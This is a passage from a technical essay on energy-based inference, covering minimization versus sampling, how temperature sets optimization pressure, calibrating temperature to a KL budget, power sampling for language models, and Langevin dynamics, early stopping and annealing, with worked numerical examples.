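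Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, go further and reject the minimum as a summary of what a translation model has learned. They compared samples with beam-search outputs on held-out sentences. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and in the frequency of words and word pairs, while the beam-search outputs were usually shorter and further from the data. A thousand samples per sentence covered, on average, only between 16.4 and 57.8 per cent of the model's probability, depending on the languages, so the distribution is too wide for any single translation to represent.

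They prefer minimum Bayes risk to returning either the lowest-energy output or one random sample. This rule draws many samples and returns the candidate that agrees best with the others on average. For example, a model might give 10 per cent probability to the empty translation and 1 per cent to each of 90 similar, sensible ones. The lowest-energy output is then the empty translation, and a single sample is empty one time in ten. Minimum Bayes risk returns a sensible translation, because most of the samples are similar to it. However, the rule needs a measure of agreement, which is another proxy that someone has to choose.

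More recent evidence suggests that the quality of the energy matters at least as much as the selection rule. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compared two scores for beam search with three language models. When the score was the model's own probability, widening the beam from one to four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points. When the score came from a separate network trained to judge each step of reasoning, the same change raised accuracy by between 3.4 and 8.9 points, with the largest gain for the weakest model. A beam of four is mild pressure, so these gains don't establish that the separate score would still help in a much wider search.

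### Which rule is easier to compute

*Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proved that a sampler can be faster than a minimizer when the energy has several valleys. Sampling is slower for bowl-shaped energies. Engineers often assume it is slower in general, because a sampler has to explore a whole distribution while a minimizer has to find only one point.

Their class consists of energies whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and which curve upwards at a rate of at least m everywhere outside a ball of radius R. Inside the ball there can be many hills and valleys. In d dimensions the paper proves the following, with κ = L/m:

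- Langevin dynamics gets within ε of the Boltzmann distribution in a number of steps of order e^(32LR²) κ² (d/ε²) log(d/ε²).
- Any search that uses the energy and its derivatives at the points it visits needs, for some energy in the class, a number of steps of order at least (LR²/ε)^(d/2) to get within ε of the minimum energy.

For fixed L, m and R, the sampling bound grows only slightly faster than the dimension d, while the minimization bound grows exponentially in d. If LR²/ε = 4 and d = 1,000, the minimization bound is about 10^301 steps, ignoring constant factors. The proof uses a function whose minimum lies in one of exponentially many small balls packed into the region of radius R, so a search can do no better than try them in turn.

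In the minimization bound, ε is a gap in energy, while in the sampling bound it is total variation distance, the largest difference between the sampler's distribution and the Boltzmann distribution in the probability of any event. This explains much of the contrast between the bounds. A sampler with an ε of 0.01 can miss the hidden valley if that valley holds less than 1 per cent of the probability. It is fast because it doesn't have to find the deepest point. If that point is a mistake in a proxy energy, missing it helps, but if it is the only correct answer, the sampler is no use.

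Ma and colleagues also note that under their assumptions the ball holds little probability in high dimensions. As in the quadratic example, nearly all samples lie far from the centre, so the sampler rarely visits the difficult region. They show that weaker assumptions can avoid this, but the bound then grows with d³.

Sampling's advantage over minimization has other limits. At LR² = 1 the factor e^(32LR²) is about 8 × 10^13, so the theorem describes how the number of steps grows with dimension but doesn't guarantee a short run. When R = 0, the energy is a single bowl and gradient descent is faster than Langevin dynamics. When R is as large as d, minimization again has the better bound in the paper. Lowering the temperature until a sample lies close to the minimum also removes the advantage, because the paper's bound on the number of Langevin steps then becomes exponential in d.

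The paper's experiment has a similar qualification, because the two methods it compared did different jobs. Both were used to locate the centres of clusters in synthetic data, but a standard optimizer searched for the single best set of centres, while a sampler, Langevin dynamics, estimated averages. Langevin dynamics converged within 1,500 gradient evaluations in 32 dimensions, whereas the optimizer needed too many evaluations to measure in ten or more dimensions.

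*Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization* (Talwar, 2019) gives a simpler example of fast sampling. The energy changes by at most 1 per unit of distance inside a ball of radius 1. A sampler can draw random points from the ball and accept each with a probability that falls as its energy rises. At T = 1, it needs at most about 7.4 tries on average, in any number of dimensions. But finding a point whose energy is within 0.05 of the minimum can take about 5^d evaluations in d dimensions, or nearly ten million when d = 10.

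This sampler needs few tries because it applies little optimization pressure. The energies in the ball differ by at most 2, so at T = 1 no output becomes more than 7.4 times as likely as under a flat reference. At T = 0.1, the upper bound on the average number of tries rises to about 500 million.

Talwar also proves the reverse, that for some families of energies gradient descent finds a minimum easily but sampling at low temperatures is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A correct sampler has to find all the important minima, not just one, and visit them in the right proportions. In one such family, sampling is efficient above a critical temperature and NP-hard below it. Neither minimization nor sampling is therefore easier in general, and a quick, successful minimization doesn't guarantee that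 a sampler on the same energy will reach its target distribution.

### What developers use

Developers choose between minimization and sampling depending on the output. The 2025 Energy-Based Transformers minimize. Gladstone and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so a learned checker should generalize better than a learned generator. Dai and Du's 2026 tutorial treats both minimization and sampling as standard. Its ways of minimizing an energy include choosing among several sampled responses, searching over partial solutions, and refining one candidate step by step. It describes sampling for generating images or combining several fitted distributions. It also warns that a minimizer on an uneven energy can stop in different places depending on where it starts, so even a system without added noise may give varying answers.

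For ordinary language models, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sampling is now more common for open-ended text because the outputs are more varied. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beam search remains common in translation, usually with a narrow beam, and cites findings that quality falls when the beam is too wide. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, recommends beam search when the answer's length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summaries, and finds it less suitable for dialogue and stories.

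One system can use both rules. When an Energy-Based Transformer predicts text, it minimizes energy to find a probability distribution over the next word. The program then picks a word from that distribution, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random. An operator who knows only that such a system "minimizes energy" can't tell whether its sentences are minimizers or samples.

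## Setting the temperature

A designer who samples must still choose the temperature, T. T = 1 is the obvious first guess for a likelihood energy, but a cost energy has no obvious starting value. In both cases, the same T can leave the answers to one problem almost unchanged and push the answers to another nearly to the minimum energy. The mathematics of the Boltzmann distribution gives T an exact meaning and explains why its effect varies between problems.

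### The trade-off behind the formula

The proof that the Boltzmann distribution minimizes average energy plus T times the KL divergence from p0 is short. Take logarithms of the Boltzmann formula and solve for the energy:

E(y) = T log p0(y) − T log p_T(y) − T log Z

Now average both sides over any distribution q, and add T × KL(q, p0), which is T times the average of log q(y) − log p0(y). The terms in log p0 cancel, leaving

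average energy under q + T × KL(q, p0) = T × KL(q, p_T) − T log Z

The last term doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the sum is smallest when q equals p_T. Physicists call this minimum, −T log Z, the free energy.

In the five-answer example at T = 1, the minimizer's sum was 0.44 higher than the sampler's. This difference is exactly T times the KL divergence of the minimizer's distribution from the Boltzmann distribution.

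*Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity for fine-tuning language models, with rewards in place of energies. The paper also gives the limits of the free energy, which, in terms of energy, are the reference distribution's average energy (3.2 in the example) as T grows and the lowest energy as T falls to zero.

The identity also explains the earlier result that Boltzmann sampling gives the lowest average energy for its KL divergence from p0. If another distribution had a lower average energy at the same KL divergence, its sum would be below the minimum.

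### What a lower temperature buys

It is easier to follow the effect of T through b = 1/T, which grows as the temperature falls. When b increases slightly, each candidate's probability changes at the rate

p(y) × (average energy − E(y))

so candidates better than the current average gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying by E(y) and adding up over all candidates gives the first of two results:

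- Average energy falls at the rate Var(E), the variance of the energy among the sampler's current outputs.
- KL divergence from the reference rises at the rate b × Var(E).

The KL divergence equals −b × average energy − log Z. Differentiating the first term with respect to b gives −average energy + b × Var(E). The derivative of log Z is minus the average energy, so subtracting it cancels the average energy and leaves b × Var(E) as the derivative of the KL divergence.

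A variance is never negative, so lowering T can never raise the average energy or bring the output distribution closer to the reference. In the five-answer example, the variance at T = 1 is 0.62. Raising b from 1 to 1.1, which lowers T to 0.91, should reduce the average energy by about 0.06 and add about 0.06 nats of KL. Direct calculation confirms both changes.

At temperature T, one more nat of KL divergence from the reference distribution lowers average energy by about T. If the energy is travel time in minutes, a planner at T = 2 would save about two minutes by departing one more nat from normal driving. A designer can debate whether that saving justifies the extra departure, which is hard to do with a bare value of T.

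In this sense temperature is a principled control, but only over the energy the system was given. The same calculation for a true cost V shows that, as 1/T increases, the average of V falls at a rate equal to Cov(E, V), the covariance of energy and true cost among current outputs. Cooling therefore lowers the average true cost only while lower-energy outputs also tend to have lower true costs. When the first of the five answers has energy 0 but a true cost of 8, the covariance is 7.4 under the reference distribution and −2.0 at T = 1. It changes sign near T = 4.7, where over-optimization begins. Finding that temperature requires measuring V as well as E.

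### One number, many scales

Multiplying every energy by ten has the same effect as dividing T by ten. For a single fixed energy function, this is a minor problem because recalibrating T corrects it. The problem is harder when the energy scale varies within one system.

It can vary from input to input. Starting from the reference distribution and adding up the rate b × Var(E) gives, for small b,

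KL ≈ Var(E) / (2T²)

with the variance taken under the reference. Suppose energies have a standard deviation of 1 for one question and 5 for another. At T = 5 the first question's answers move 0.02 nats from the reference and the second's move 0.5, which is 25 times as far. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, derive this approximation for language models whose energy is the negative log-probability of a whole answer. They call the result a dose mismatch, and their measurements across problems show a small set of problems receiving far stronger reweighting than the others.

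Dividing each question's energies by their standard deviation equalizes the KL divergence across questions only at high temperatures. At low temperatures, the outcome depends on a few extreme candidates that barely affect the standard deviation.

The scale can also vary between separately trained parts of one energy. T rescales all the parts together, so each part needs its own weight. Wang and colleagues fit these weights by drawing candidates from a reference model, scoring them with a trusted measure of quality, and adjusting the weights to raise the average quality of the reweighted candidates. They allow negative weights in case a proxy turns out to be negatively correlated with quality.

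This determines the relative scales better than the overall scale. For yes-or-no questions and normally distributed scores, Wang and colleagues show that only the ratios between the best weights are fixed. They also show that a sample's expected accuracy keeps rising as all the weights grow together, which is equivalent to lowering T toward zero. Their fitting procedure can include a penalty on large weights to stop this growth, but the designer chooses the size of the penalty and so still partly chooses T.

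### Sudden changes

Both rates in the earlier derivation depend on Var(E), which changes with T, sometimes sharply. Suppose all candidates have the same energy except those in one region, which has a reference probability of one in a million and an energy 9.22 lower.

| Temperature | Share of samples from the region | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 9% | 0.96 |
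| 0.667 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 13.6 |

Halving T from 2 to 1 makes almost no difference an operator would notice, but halving it again to 0.5 moves nearly all the output into a region that was one in a million. The variance of the energy is 0.84 at T = 1 and about 21 at T = 0.667, so a small step in the inverse temperature b changes the average energy 25 times as much at the lower temperature.

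The general rule follows from comparing two weights. A region with reference probability ε and an energy advantage D has weight ε × exp(D/T), against about 1 for everything else. It takes over when

D/T > log(1/ε)

that is, when its energy advantage, measured in units of T, exceeds the logarithm of its rarity. This is the earlier result for a single mistaken candidate, extended to a region of any size. If the other candidates differ in energy, D is the gap between the region's free energy and theirs, each computed with the reference distribution restricted to that group.

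The switch becomes sharper as the region becomes rarer. Moving a one-in-a-million region from 1 to 99 per cent of samples requires a 50 per cent cut in temperature, whatever the value of D. For a one-in-a-billion region, the cut is 36 per cent. For a region with reference probability 10^−100, which is not unusual among long texts or plans, it is 4 per cent. An operator lowering T in 10 per cent steps would then see the region go from almost none of the samples to almost all of them in one step.

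Inspecting the outputs gives limited warning. At T = 2, a batch of 1,000 samples has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any from the region in the table. At T = 1, a batch of the same size would include about ten, and a reviewer who examined the lowest-energy outputs would probably find them.

The same rule determines whether a sampler respects a constraint. Dai and Du describe combining requirements by adding energies, each of which is 0 where its requirement holds and a large constant C where it fails. A minimizer satisfies all the requirements, if that is possible, for any positive C. A sampler does so reliably only if C is large compared with T times the logarithm of the rarity of acceptable candidates. If one candidate in a million meets every requirement and the rest each fail one, then at T = 1 a C of 10 gives acceptable outputs only 2 per cent of the time, and a C of 20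 gives them 99.8 per cent of the time. The designer wants the small low-energy region to dominate the samples here, though this would be a danger if the region were a mistake.

### Calibrating to a budget

Since the meaning of T depends on the energy, it makes more sense to choose a budget for the departure from the reference and then find the temperature that uses it. Reference samples are enough for this, provided the budget is modest:

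1. Draw N candidates from the reference distribution and compute their energies.
2. Pick a trial temperature, weight each candidate by exp(−E/T), and divide by the total so that the weights W add up to 1.
3. Estimate the KL divergence as the sum of W × log(N × W) over the candidates.
4. Lower T if the estimate is below the budget and raise it if the estimate is above, reusing the same candidates.
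5. Compute the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight.
6. Run the real sampler at the chosen T and compare its average energy with the weighted average from the reference candidates.

Step 4 always converges, because the weighted candidates form their own small Boltzmann distribution, whose KL can only rise as T falls. In the five-answer example, a budget of 0.5 nats gives T = 1.35. Multiplying the energies by ten would raise T to 13.5 and leave the outputs unchanged.

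The estimate in step 3 cannot exceed log N, which is 6.9 for 1,000 candidates, however far the true distribution has moved, and it becomes unreliable well below that limit. With normally distributed energies and T = 0.33, the true KL is 4.61, but the lowest of 1,000 reference draws typically has an energy of about −3.2. Around 40 per cent of the sampler's outputs have lower energies than that, so the calibration would have no data on them.

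The effective sample size usually reveals this problem. Dividing N by the effective sample size and subtracting 1 estimates the chi-squared divergence, which is 9,999 here, so an effective sample of 100 would take about a million reference draws. If only a handful of candidates carry most of the weight, it is safer to draw more or stay at a higher temperature. Yang and colleagues use weighted reference samples to estimate how often a sharpened language model would give each answer. They prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N when the maximum probability ratio is finite.

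The calibration can be wrong even when the effective sample size is good. With 100,000 reference draws, the chance of missing the one-in-a-million region in the table is 90 per cent. All the energies drawn would then be equal, and at every temperature the procedure would give a KL of zero and an effective sample size of 100,000, the maximum, even though the true KL at T = 0.5 is 13.6.

Searching directly for low-energy candidates is a useful supplement to random draws because it can reach regions they miss. If the search finds a candidate 9.22 below the typical energy, then by the rule, at T = 1, the region around it dominates the distribution if that region's reference probability is above about one in 10,000. A language model can compute the candidate's own reference probability, which is a lower limit for the region's. Failing to find such a candidate is weaker evidence, since the search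 may have missed it.

Designers also have to decide whether to calibrate T once or for every input. A single T produces the dose mismatch described above. Forcing every input to the same KL causes a different problem when an input's energies differ only by noise, because the procedure then lowers T until the noise alone brings the KL up to the target. It seems better to treat the target as a ceiling, using one default temperature and raising it only for inputs that would otherwise exceed the ceiling. Even then, a KL ceiling gives only the weak protection against rare disasters calculated earlier.

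### Energies fitted to data

Engineers who design proteins with likelihood energies often sample below the natural baseline of T = 1 because lower temperatures yield working enzymes. Fields, Ngampruetikorn and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding temperature tuning in energy-based models* (2025). They drew a limited number of training examples from artificial systems whose true distribution they knew, fitted an energy to those examples, and sampled the fitted model at various temperatures.

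Each temperature was scored by the KL divergence of the model's outputs from the true distribution. This is the average surprise of the outputs under the true distribution minus the entropy of the outputs, so it is lower when outputs are more realistic and more diverse. Lowering the temperature makes outputs more realistic but less diverse, and the best temperature balances the two.

Their smallest system has ten states, of which three are realistic, with low energy, and seven are unrealistic, with an energy 5 higher. In the example they show, all ten training draws happened to come from just two of the realistic states. The fitted model therefore classed the third realistic state with the unrealistic ones. Working through their formulas gives these results:

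| Probability of | Truth | Fitted model, T = 1 | Fitted model, T = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven unrealistic states | 1.5% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| The realistic state missing from the data | 33% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

T = 0.84 scores best. The fitted model had too little data to learn how rare the unrealistic states are, so it gave them too much probability, and lowering the temperature partly corrects this. But it also makes the missing state, which was already too rare, even rarer, so no single temperature can correct both errors.

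The best temperature is sensitive to facts a practitioner wouldn't know, such as the true energy gap. The paper's text gives the gap as 5, but a figure caption gives it as 4, and with a gap of 4 the same formula puts the best temperature at 1.05. A modest change in the true gap therefore determines whether the sampler should run colder or hotter than the fit.

Larger experiments showed the same pattern. One used 20 realistic and 80 unrealistic states, with 50 repetitions at each combination of gap and sample size. Another used a four-by-four grid of magnets that each point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours, and the model had to learn which pairs interact. In one run with 93 training examples, the fitted model gave too little probability to the first three energy levels above the minimum and too much to the higher ones. Each of those higher states is improbable,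 but there are so many that together they account for most of the loss of realism.

Fields and colleagues conclude that when data are scarce, the temperature should be lowered if the gap is large and may need to be raised if the gap is small, while T = 1 needs no correction when data are plentiful. When they instead scored models by the KL divergence of the truth from the model, which heavily penalizes missing states, lowering the temperature never helped.

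These systems are tiny, and finding the best temperature required the true distribution, so the study is more useful for explaining existing practice than for choosing a temperature. It does weaken the case for T = 1 as the default. It also shows that a temperature below 1 may correct a fitting error instead of adding optimization pressure, and the value alone is not enough to tell which.

### Sharpening whole answers

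Language models give the most familiar example of a temperature, but theirs usually acts on one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, rescales, draws a token and moves on. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose raising the probability of the complete answer to a power α instead:

p_α(answer) is proportional to p(answer)^α

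This power distribution is a Boltzmann distribution. Its temperature is 1/(α − 1) when the model itself is the reference and −log p is the energy, so α = 1 applies no optimization pressure and α = 4 corresponds to a temperature of 1/3.

The two methods are not equivalent, although people often assume they are. A slightly rescaled version of Karan and Du's example shows the difference. In it, a model writes two-token answers from the letters a and b, and never writes aa.

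| Answer | Model | Per-token temperature of 0.5 | Whole answer, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 39% | 56% |
| ba | 28% | 30% | 22% |
| bb | 28% | 30% | 22% |

In this example, lowering the per-token temperature makes the most likely answer, ab, less likely. The first token is b with probability 56 per cent, so sharpening that choice favours b, even though b leads only to two answers that are each less likely than ab. The probability of ab falls to zero as the per-token temperature approaches zero, whereas under the power distribution it approaches one as α grows.

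Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference between the power distribution and per-token temperature as a correction factor. The power distribution's weight for a next token is the per-token weight multiplied by the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations, each raised to the power α. In the example, where α = 2, this factor is 1 for a, which has a single certain continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b, which has two equally likely ones. The two methods agree at the last token, where nothing is left to continue. The free-energy results therefore hold for the power distribution but not for per-token temperature. Lowering the per-token temperature can raise the average energy of whole answers.

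The correction factor depends on every possible continuation, so nobody can compute it exactly for real text. Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler. The sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there to the end of the block, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the two versions' probabilities. It attempts ten such rewrites before starting the next block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

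Sampling from the power distribution with α = 4, the best value found, raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent. This is close to the 78.5 per cent reached by a version trained on such problems with reinforcement learning. A low per-token temperature alone gave 69.0 per cent, so most of the gain didn't require the power distribution.

Later tests were less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) tested the same sampler on three other models. The sampler raised MATH500 scores by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling at a per-token temperature of 0.6, but gave no consistent gain on problems from AIME, a harder competition. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and the share ending in repetition roughly doubled to 13.1 per cent.

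One reason may be that the samplers don't reach their target. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) examined three, including a faster one from *Power-SMC* (2026). This sampler extends many partial answers together, weights them, and periodically replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. Starting from 64 partial answers, its effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the 64 final answers descended from only six distinct beginnings. On the question the paper plots, the sampler's outputs had nearly the same log-probabilities at α = 1.5, 2 and 4.

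The takeover rule explains this insensitivity. Log-probabilities of long texts can differ by tens or hundreds of nats, so among a few dozen candidates, any α noticeably above 1 gives almost all the weight to the most likely one. Changing α within that range has almost no effect, and the system behaves as a search for probable text. Talwar and colleagues found that a plain search that keeps and duplicates the most probable partial answers recovers most of the accuracy gains.

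A model fine-tuned to match the power distribution directly did produce more probable outputs as α rose, but it was more accurate than sampling at a low per-token temperature only where the original model already suited the task. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports better results from a different training method, with accuracy on MATH500 up to 23.0 points higher than the untrained model's at the same temperature. It also estimates the trained models' effective exponent, which ranged from 1.19 to 2.02 depending on a training coefficient. It is therefore still disputed whether the power distribution is a worthwhile target. There is less doubt that operators should measure the sharpening a system achieves, because the α in its configuration file may be a poor guide to it.

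Even exact power sampling can hurt when a system combines several answers. Suppose three different lines of reasoning, each with probability 10 per cent, lead to the right answer, and one with probability 15 per cent leads to a particular wrong answer. The remaining 55 per cent is spread thinly over thousands of others. Raising each probability to the fourth power and renormalizing removes the thin tail. This increases the right answer's probability from 30 to 37 per cent and the wrong answer's from 15 to 63 per cent. A single sample is now more likely to be right, but a majority vote over many samples switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

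Yang and colleagues found this effect in practice. Replacing ordinary samples with power samples at α = 4 lowered the accuracy of voting in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. They then replaced each answer's log-probability with its rank among answers to the same problem, which evens out the optimization pressure across problems. They also stopped increasing the weight near the top of the ranking, so that a few answers couldn't dominate the samples. Together, these changes reversed the losses with the same number of samples.

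## Choosing the number of inference steps

A sampler's temperature helps determine the distribution it reaches if it runs long enough. Deployed systems stop after a fixed number of updates, often well before that point, so the step count also affects the output. Whether the step count controls optimization pressure depends mainly on whether the updates include random noise.

### Descent and Langevin dynamics

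Both methods start from a candidate y, often a random one, and repeatedly update it using the gradient of the energy, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent moves a short way in the opposite direction:

y ← y − η × gradient of E(y)

The positive number η is the step size. Langevin dynamics makes the same move and then adds noise:

y ← y − η × gradient of E(y) + √(2ηT) × ξ

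Here ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution in each coordinate. The gradient moves the candidate downhill, while the noise moves it in random directions, including uphill. The factor √(2ηT) scales the noise so that, over many small steps, the candidate visits each region in proportion to its probability under the Boltzmann distribution at temperature T. At T = 0 the noise term is zero and the update is ordinary gradient descent.

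For the energy E = y²/2, the gradient is y. With η = 0.1, each descent step moves a candidate 10 per cent closer to the minimum, from 2 to 1.8 and then to 1.62. Langevin dynamics at T = 0.25 takes the same gradient step and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22.

Many programs set the standard deviation σ of the noise separately from the step size. They still imply a temperature, because setting σ equal to √(2ηT) gives

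T = σ² / (2η)

Tripling the step size with the noise unchanged therefore cuts the temperature to a third, even if no setting called "temperature" has moved.

The update above also assumes a flat reference distribution. To sample from the version that includes p0, a program has to add −T log p0(y) to the energy before taking the gradient. Without this term, p0 can affect the output only through the starting candidates, and that effect fades as the run continues.

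### How far each method moves

Suppose the starting candidates follow a standard normal distribution, with variance 1, which also serves as the reference. Each descent step multiplies every candidate by 0.9 and so multiplies the variance by 0.81. A Langevin step at T = 0.25 does the same and then adds 0.05 to the variance. The outputs stay normal with mean zero, and if their variance is s, their KL divergence from the start is

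KL = ½ (s − 1 − log s)

The table gives this divergence in nats for one dimension.

| Steps | Descent | Langevin, T = 0.01 | Langevin, T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 3.71 | 1.77 | 0.30 |
| Long run | no limit | 1.78 | 0.30 |

Under descent, the KL eventually grows by about 0.105 nats with each step, without limit. Under Langevin dynamics at T = 0.25, the shrinking and the noise balance at a variance of 0.263. This is slightly above the exact Boltzmann variance of 0.25, which corresponds to a KL of 0.32, because the steps have finite size. The step count therefore sets the pressure under descent, while under Langevin dynamics the temperature limits the pressure and the step count determines how close the output gets to that limit.

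After ten steps, descent and Langevin dynamics at T = 0.01 differ by only 0.03 nats, so an operator who never runs more would hardly notice switching between them. These figures add up over independent coordinates, so with 1,000 coordinates, 40 steps of descent move about 3,700 nats from the start, compared with about 300 for Langevin dynamics at T = 0.25.

More Langevin steps don't always lower the energy. At T = 1 the starting distribution is already the Boltzmann distribution for this energy, so a longer run barely changes it. At T = 4 a longer run raises the average energy per coordinate from 0.5 to about 2.

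The effect of a given number of steps depends on the step size η and the scale of the energy. Forty steps of size 0.05 have nearly the same effect as twenty of size 0.1 (1.56 nats against 1.61). With η = 0.1, descent reaches the minimum in a single step if we multiply the energy by ten, but if we multiply it by more than twenty, each step overshoots so far that the energy rises.

For descent on other smooth energies, an engineer can calculate the KL after a given number of steps from the energy's second derivatives. If H is the matrix of second derivatives at the current candidate, one step changes the log-density of the outputs there by −log |det(1 − ηH)|, because the step squeezes nearby candidates together. To get the KL, the engineer adds these changes to the starting log-density, subtracts the reference log-density at the final candidate, and averages over many runs. The calculation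 requires steps small enough that two starting candidates never land on the same point, and it takes a lot of compute for large networks.

### Early stopping acts unevenly

Early stopping means deliberately halting descent before it reaches a minimum. It is an attractive way to limit optimization pressure because it requires no extra computation or sampling theory, but it doesn't limit pressure equally in all directions.

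With step size η, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa along a direction with curvature a. After 20 steps with η = 0.1, 12 per cent of the distance remains in a direction with curvature 1, and 98 per cent remains in a shallower direction with curvature 0.01. The KL divergences are 1.61 and 0.0004 nats, respectively. The shallow direction needs about 2,100 steps to get as far as the steep one does in 20.

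Whether stopping early helps depends on which part of the energy is wrong. If the steep direction represents a well-tested collision penalty and the shallow one a doubtful estimate of passenger comfort, stopping early gives most of the benefit of the penalty while the estimate has little effect. If the steep slope is an artefact of training, the same 20 steps cause 88 per cent of the damage and give 2 per cent of the benefit. Learned networks can have sharp slopes that nobody intended, so the steep direction needs checking before early stopping is relied on.

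Adding a reference distribution p0 to the Langevin update also affects the two directions differently, but it limits both. At T = 0.25, with a standard normal p0, the long-run variances are about 0.20 in the steep direction and 0.96 in the shallow one, and the KL divergences are 0.40 and 0.0004, respectively. Without p0, the variance in the shallow direction grows to 25, so the sampler produces candidates far outside the starting distribution even though their average energy along that direction is higher than at the start.

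Early stopping limits how far descent can move a candidate, even if the energy is wrong. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, then n steps with step size η move the candidate at most nηG from its start. A program can enforce the limit on gradient length by shortening any gradient longer than G. This guarantee is useful when only a large change could cause harm, as when a planner adjusts a path that a person has already approved, but it helps little when a small change can be disastrous.

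### Barriers between valleys

The quadratic energy has a single valley. Learned energies usually have many, and a candidate moving from one to another must first climb the barrier between them. A standard approximation from the theory of chemical reactions gives the average time this takes as a constant multiplied by

exp(barrier / T)

The constant depends on the curvature at the bottom of the valley and at the top of the barrier, and I set it to 1 here.

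With a barrier of 10, the escape time is about 22,000 time units at T = 1 and about 485 million at T = 0.5. One time unit is 1/η steps, so at η = 0.1 escape takes about 220,000 steps at T = 1 and nearly five billion at T = 0.5.

Where a cold chain ends up therefore depends mostly on where it starts. Suppose the chain starts in valley A. Valley B is equally wide, but a training error makes its energy 5 lower. The barrier between them is 10 above the bottom of A. The table compares B's share of the Boltzmann distribution with its approximate share after 1,000 steps of size 0.1.

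| Temperature | B's share in the long run | B's share after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 48% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 0.00002% |

Lowering the temperature increases B's share in the long run but reduces it in the short run. An operator who tested only short runs would conclude that lower temperatures are safer in this case. That conclusion would hold only until someone ran the chain longer, started it elsewhere or used a sampler that crosses barriers more easily.

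Descent with small steps can't cross barriers. Each run ends in the valley whose slopes it started on, so if the starting candidates come from p0, the chance of ending in a valley equals the probability p0 gives to its slopes. A mistaken valley whose slopes hold one-millionth of the starting probability traps about one run in a million, however deep it is. A Boltzmann sampler gives no such protection against deep errors. The protection weakens if the system runs descent from many starts and keeps the result with the lowest energy. With 1,000 starts, the chance of returning the mistake rises to about 0.1 per cent.

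### Annealing

Simulated annealing deals with barriers by starting the sampler at a high temperature, so that it moves freely between valleys, and cooling it gradually until it settles in one.

Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, established how slow the cooling must be when the number of candidates is finite. Let D be the depth of the deepest valley that doesn't contain a global minimum, where depth means the climb needed to reach somewhere lower. Under mild conditions on how the candidates connect, the chance of being at a global minimum tends to 1 exactly when the sum over all steps k of

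exp(−D / T_k)

is infinite. For the schedule T_k = c / log(k + 1), each term equals (k + 1)^(−D/c), and the sum is infinite only if c is at least D. With D = 10, the fastest such schedule reaches T = 1 after about 22,000 steps and T = 0.5 after about 485 million.

Practical schedules cool much faster than Hajek's condition allows, so the system may get stuck in a local minimum. Meeting the condition doesn't make a partly wrong energy safe to minimize, because it guarantees that the system finds the global minimum even if that minimum is a mistake. The start and end temperatures alone don't determine the optimization pressure, since slower cooling between them gives the sampler more time to find the global minimum.

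### Repeating a mild setting

Running a Langevin chain for longer at a fixed temperature never takes it past the Boltzmann distribution for that temperature. Repeated reweighting behaves differently. One exact round of reweighting by exp(−E/T) turns p0 into a distribution proportional to p0 exp(−E/T). If that result becomes the reference for a second round, the new distribution is proportional to p0 exp(−2E/T). After n rounds it is proportional to

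p0 exp(−nE/T)

which is a single round at temperature T/n. Repetition therefore undoes a mild temperature.

In the five-answer example, one round at T = 5 gave the lowest average true cost, about 4.1. Five rounds at T = 5 are equivalent to one at T = 1, where the true cost is 5.7, and ten are equivalent to one at T = 0.5, where it is 7.1. Comparing each round only with the previous one would understate how far the distribution has moved. The first round moves it 0.13 nats and the fifth only 0.013, but after five rounds it is 0.66 nats from the original reference.

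This can happen when developers fine-tune a model on its own selected outputs, adopt the result as the new reference and repeat the process. Planners that reweight their own samples several times before each action can also compound the pressure. Keeping the original p0 in the objective prevents this compounding, because a second round with the same reference, energy and temperature has the same optimum as the first.

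### Short and long runs in image models

The number of inference steps also affects the energy function that training produces. Maximum-likelihood training needs samples from the current model, and drawing them exactly would take an extremely long chain, so developers use short chains instead. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, define a short chain by its starting distribution, step size and fixed number of steps. These determine its output distribution, which generally differs from the Boltzmann distribution.

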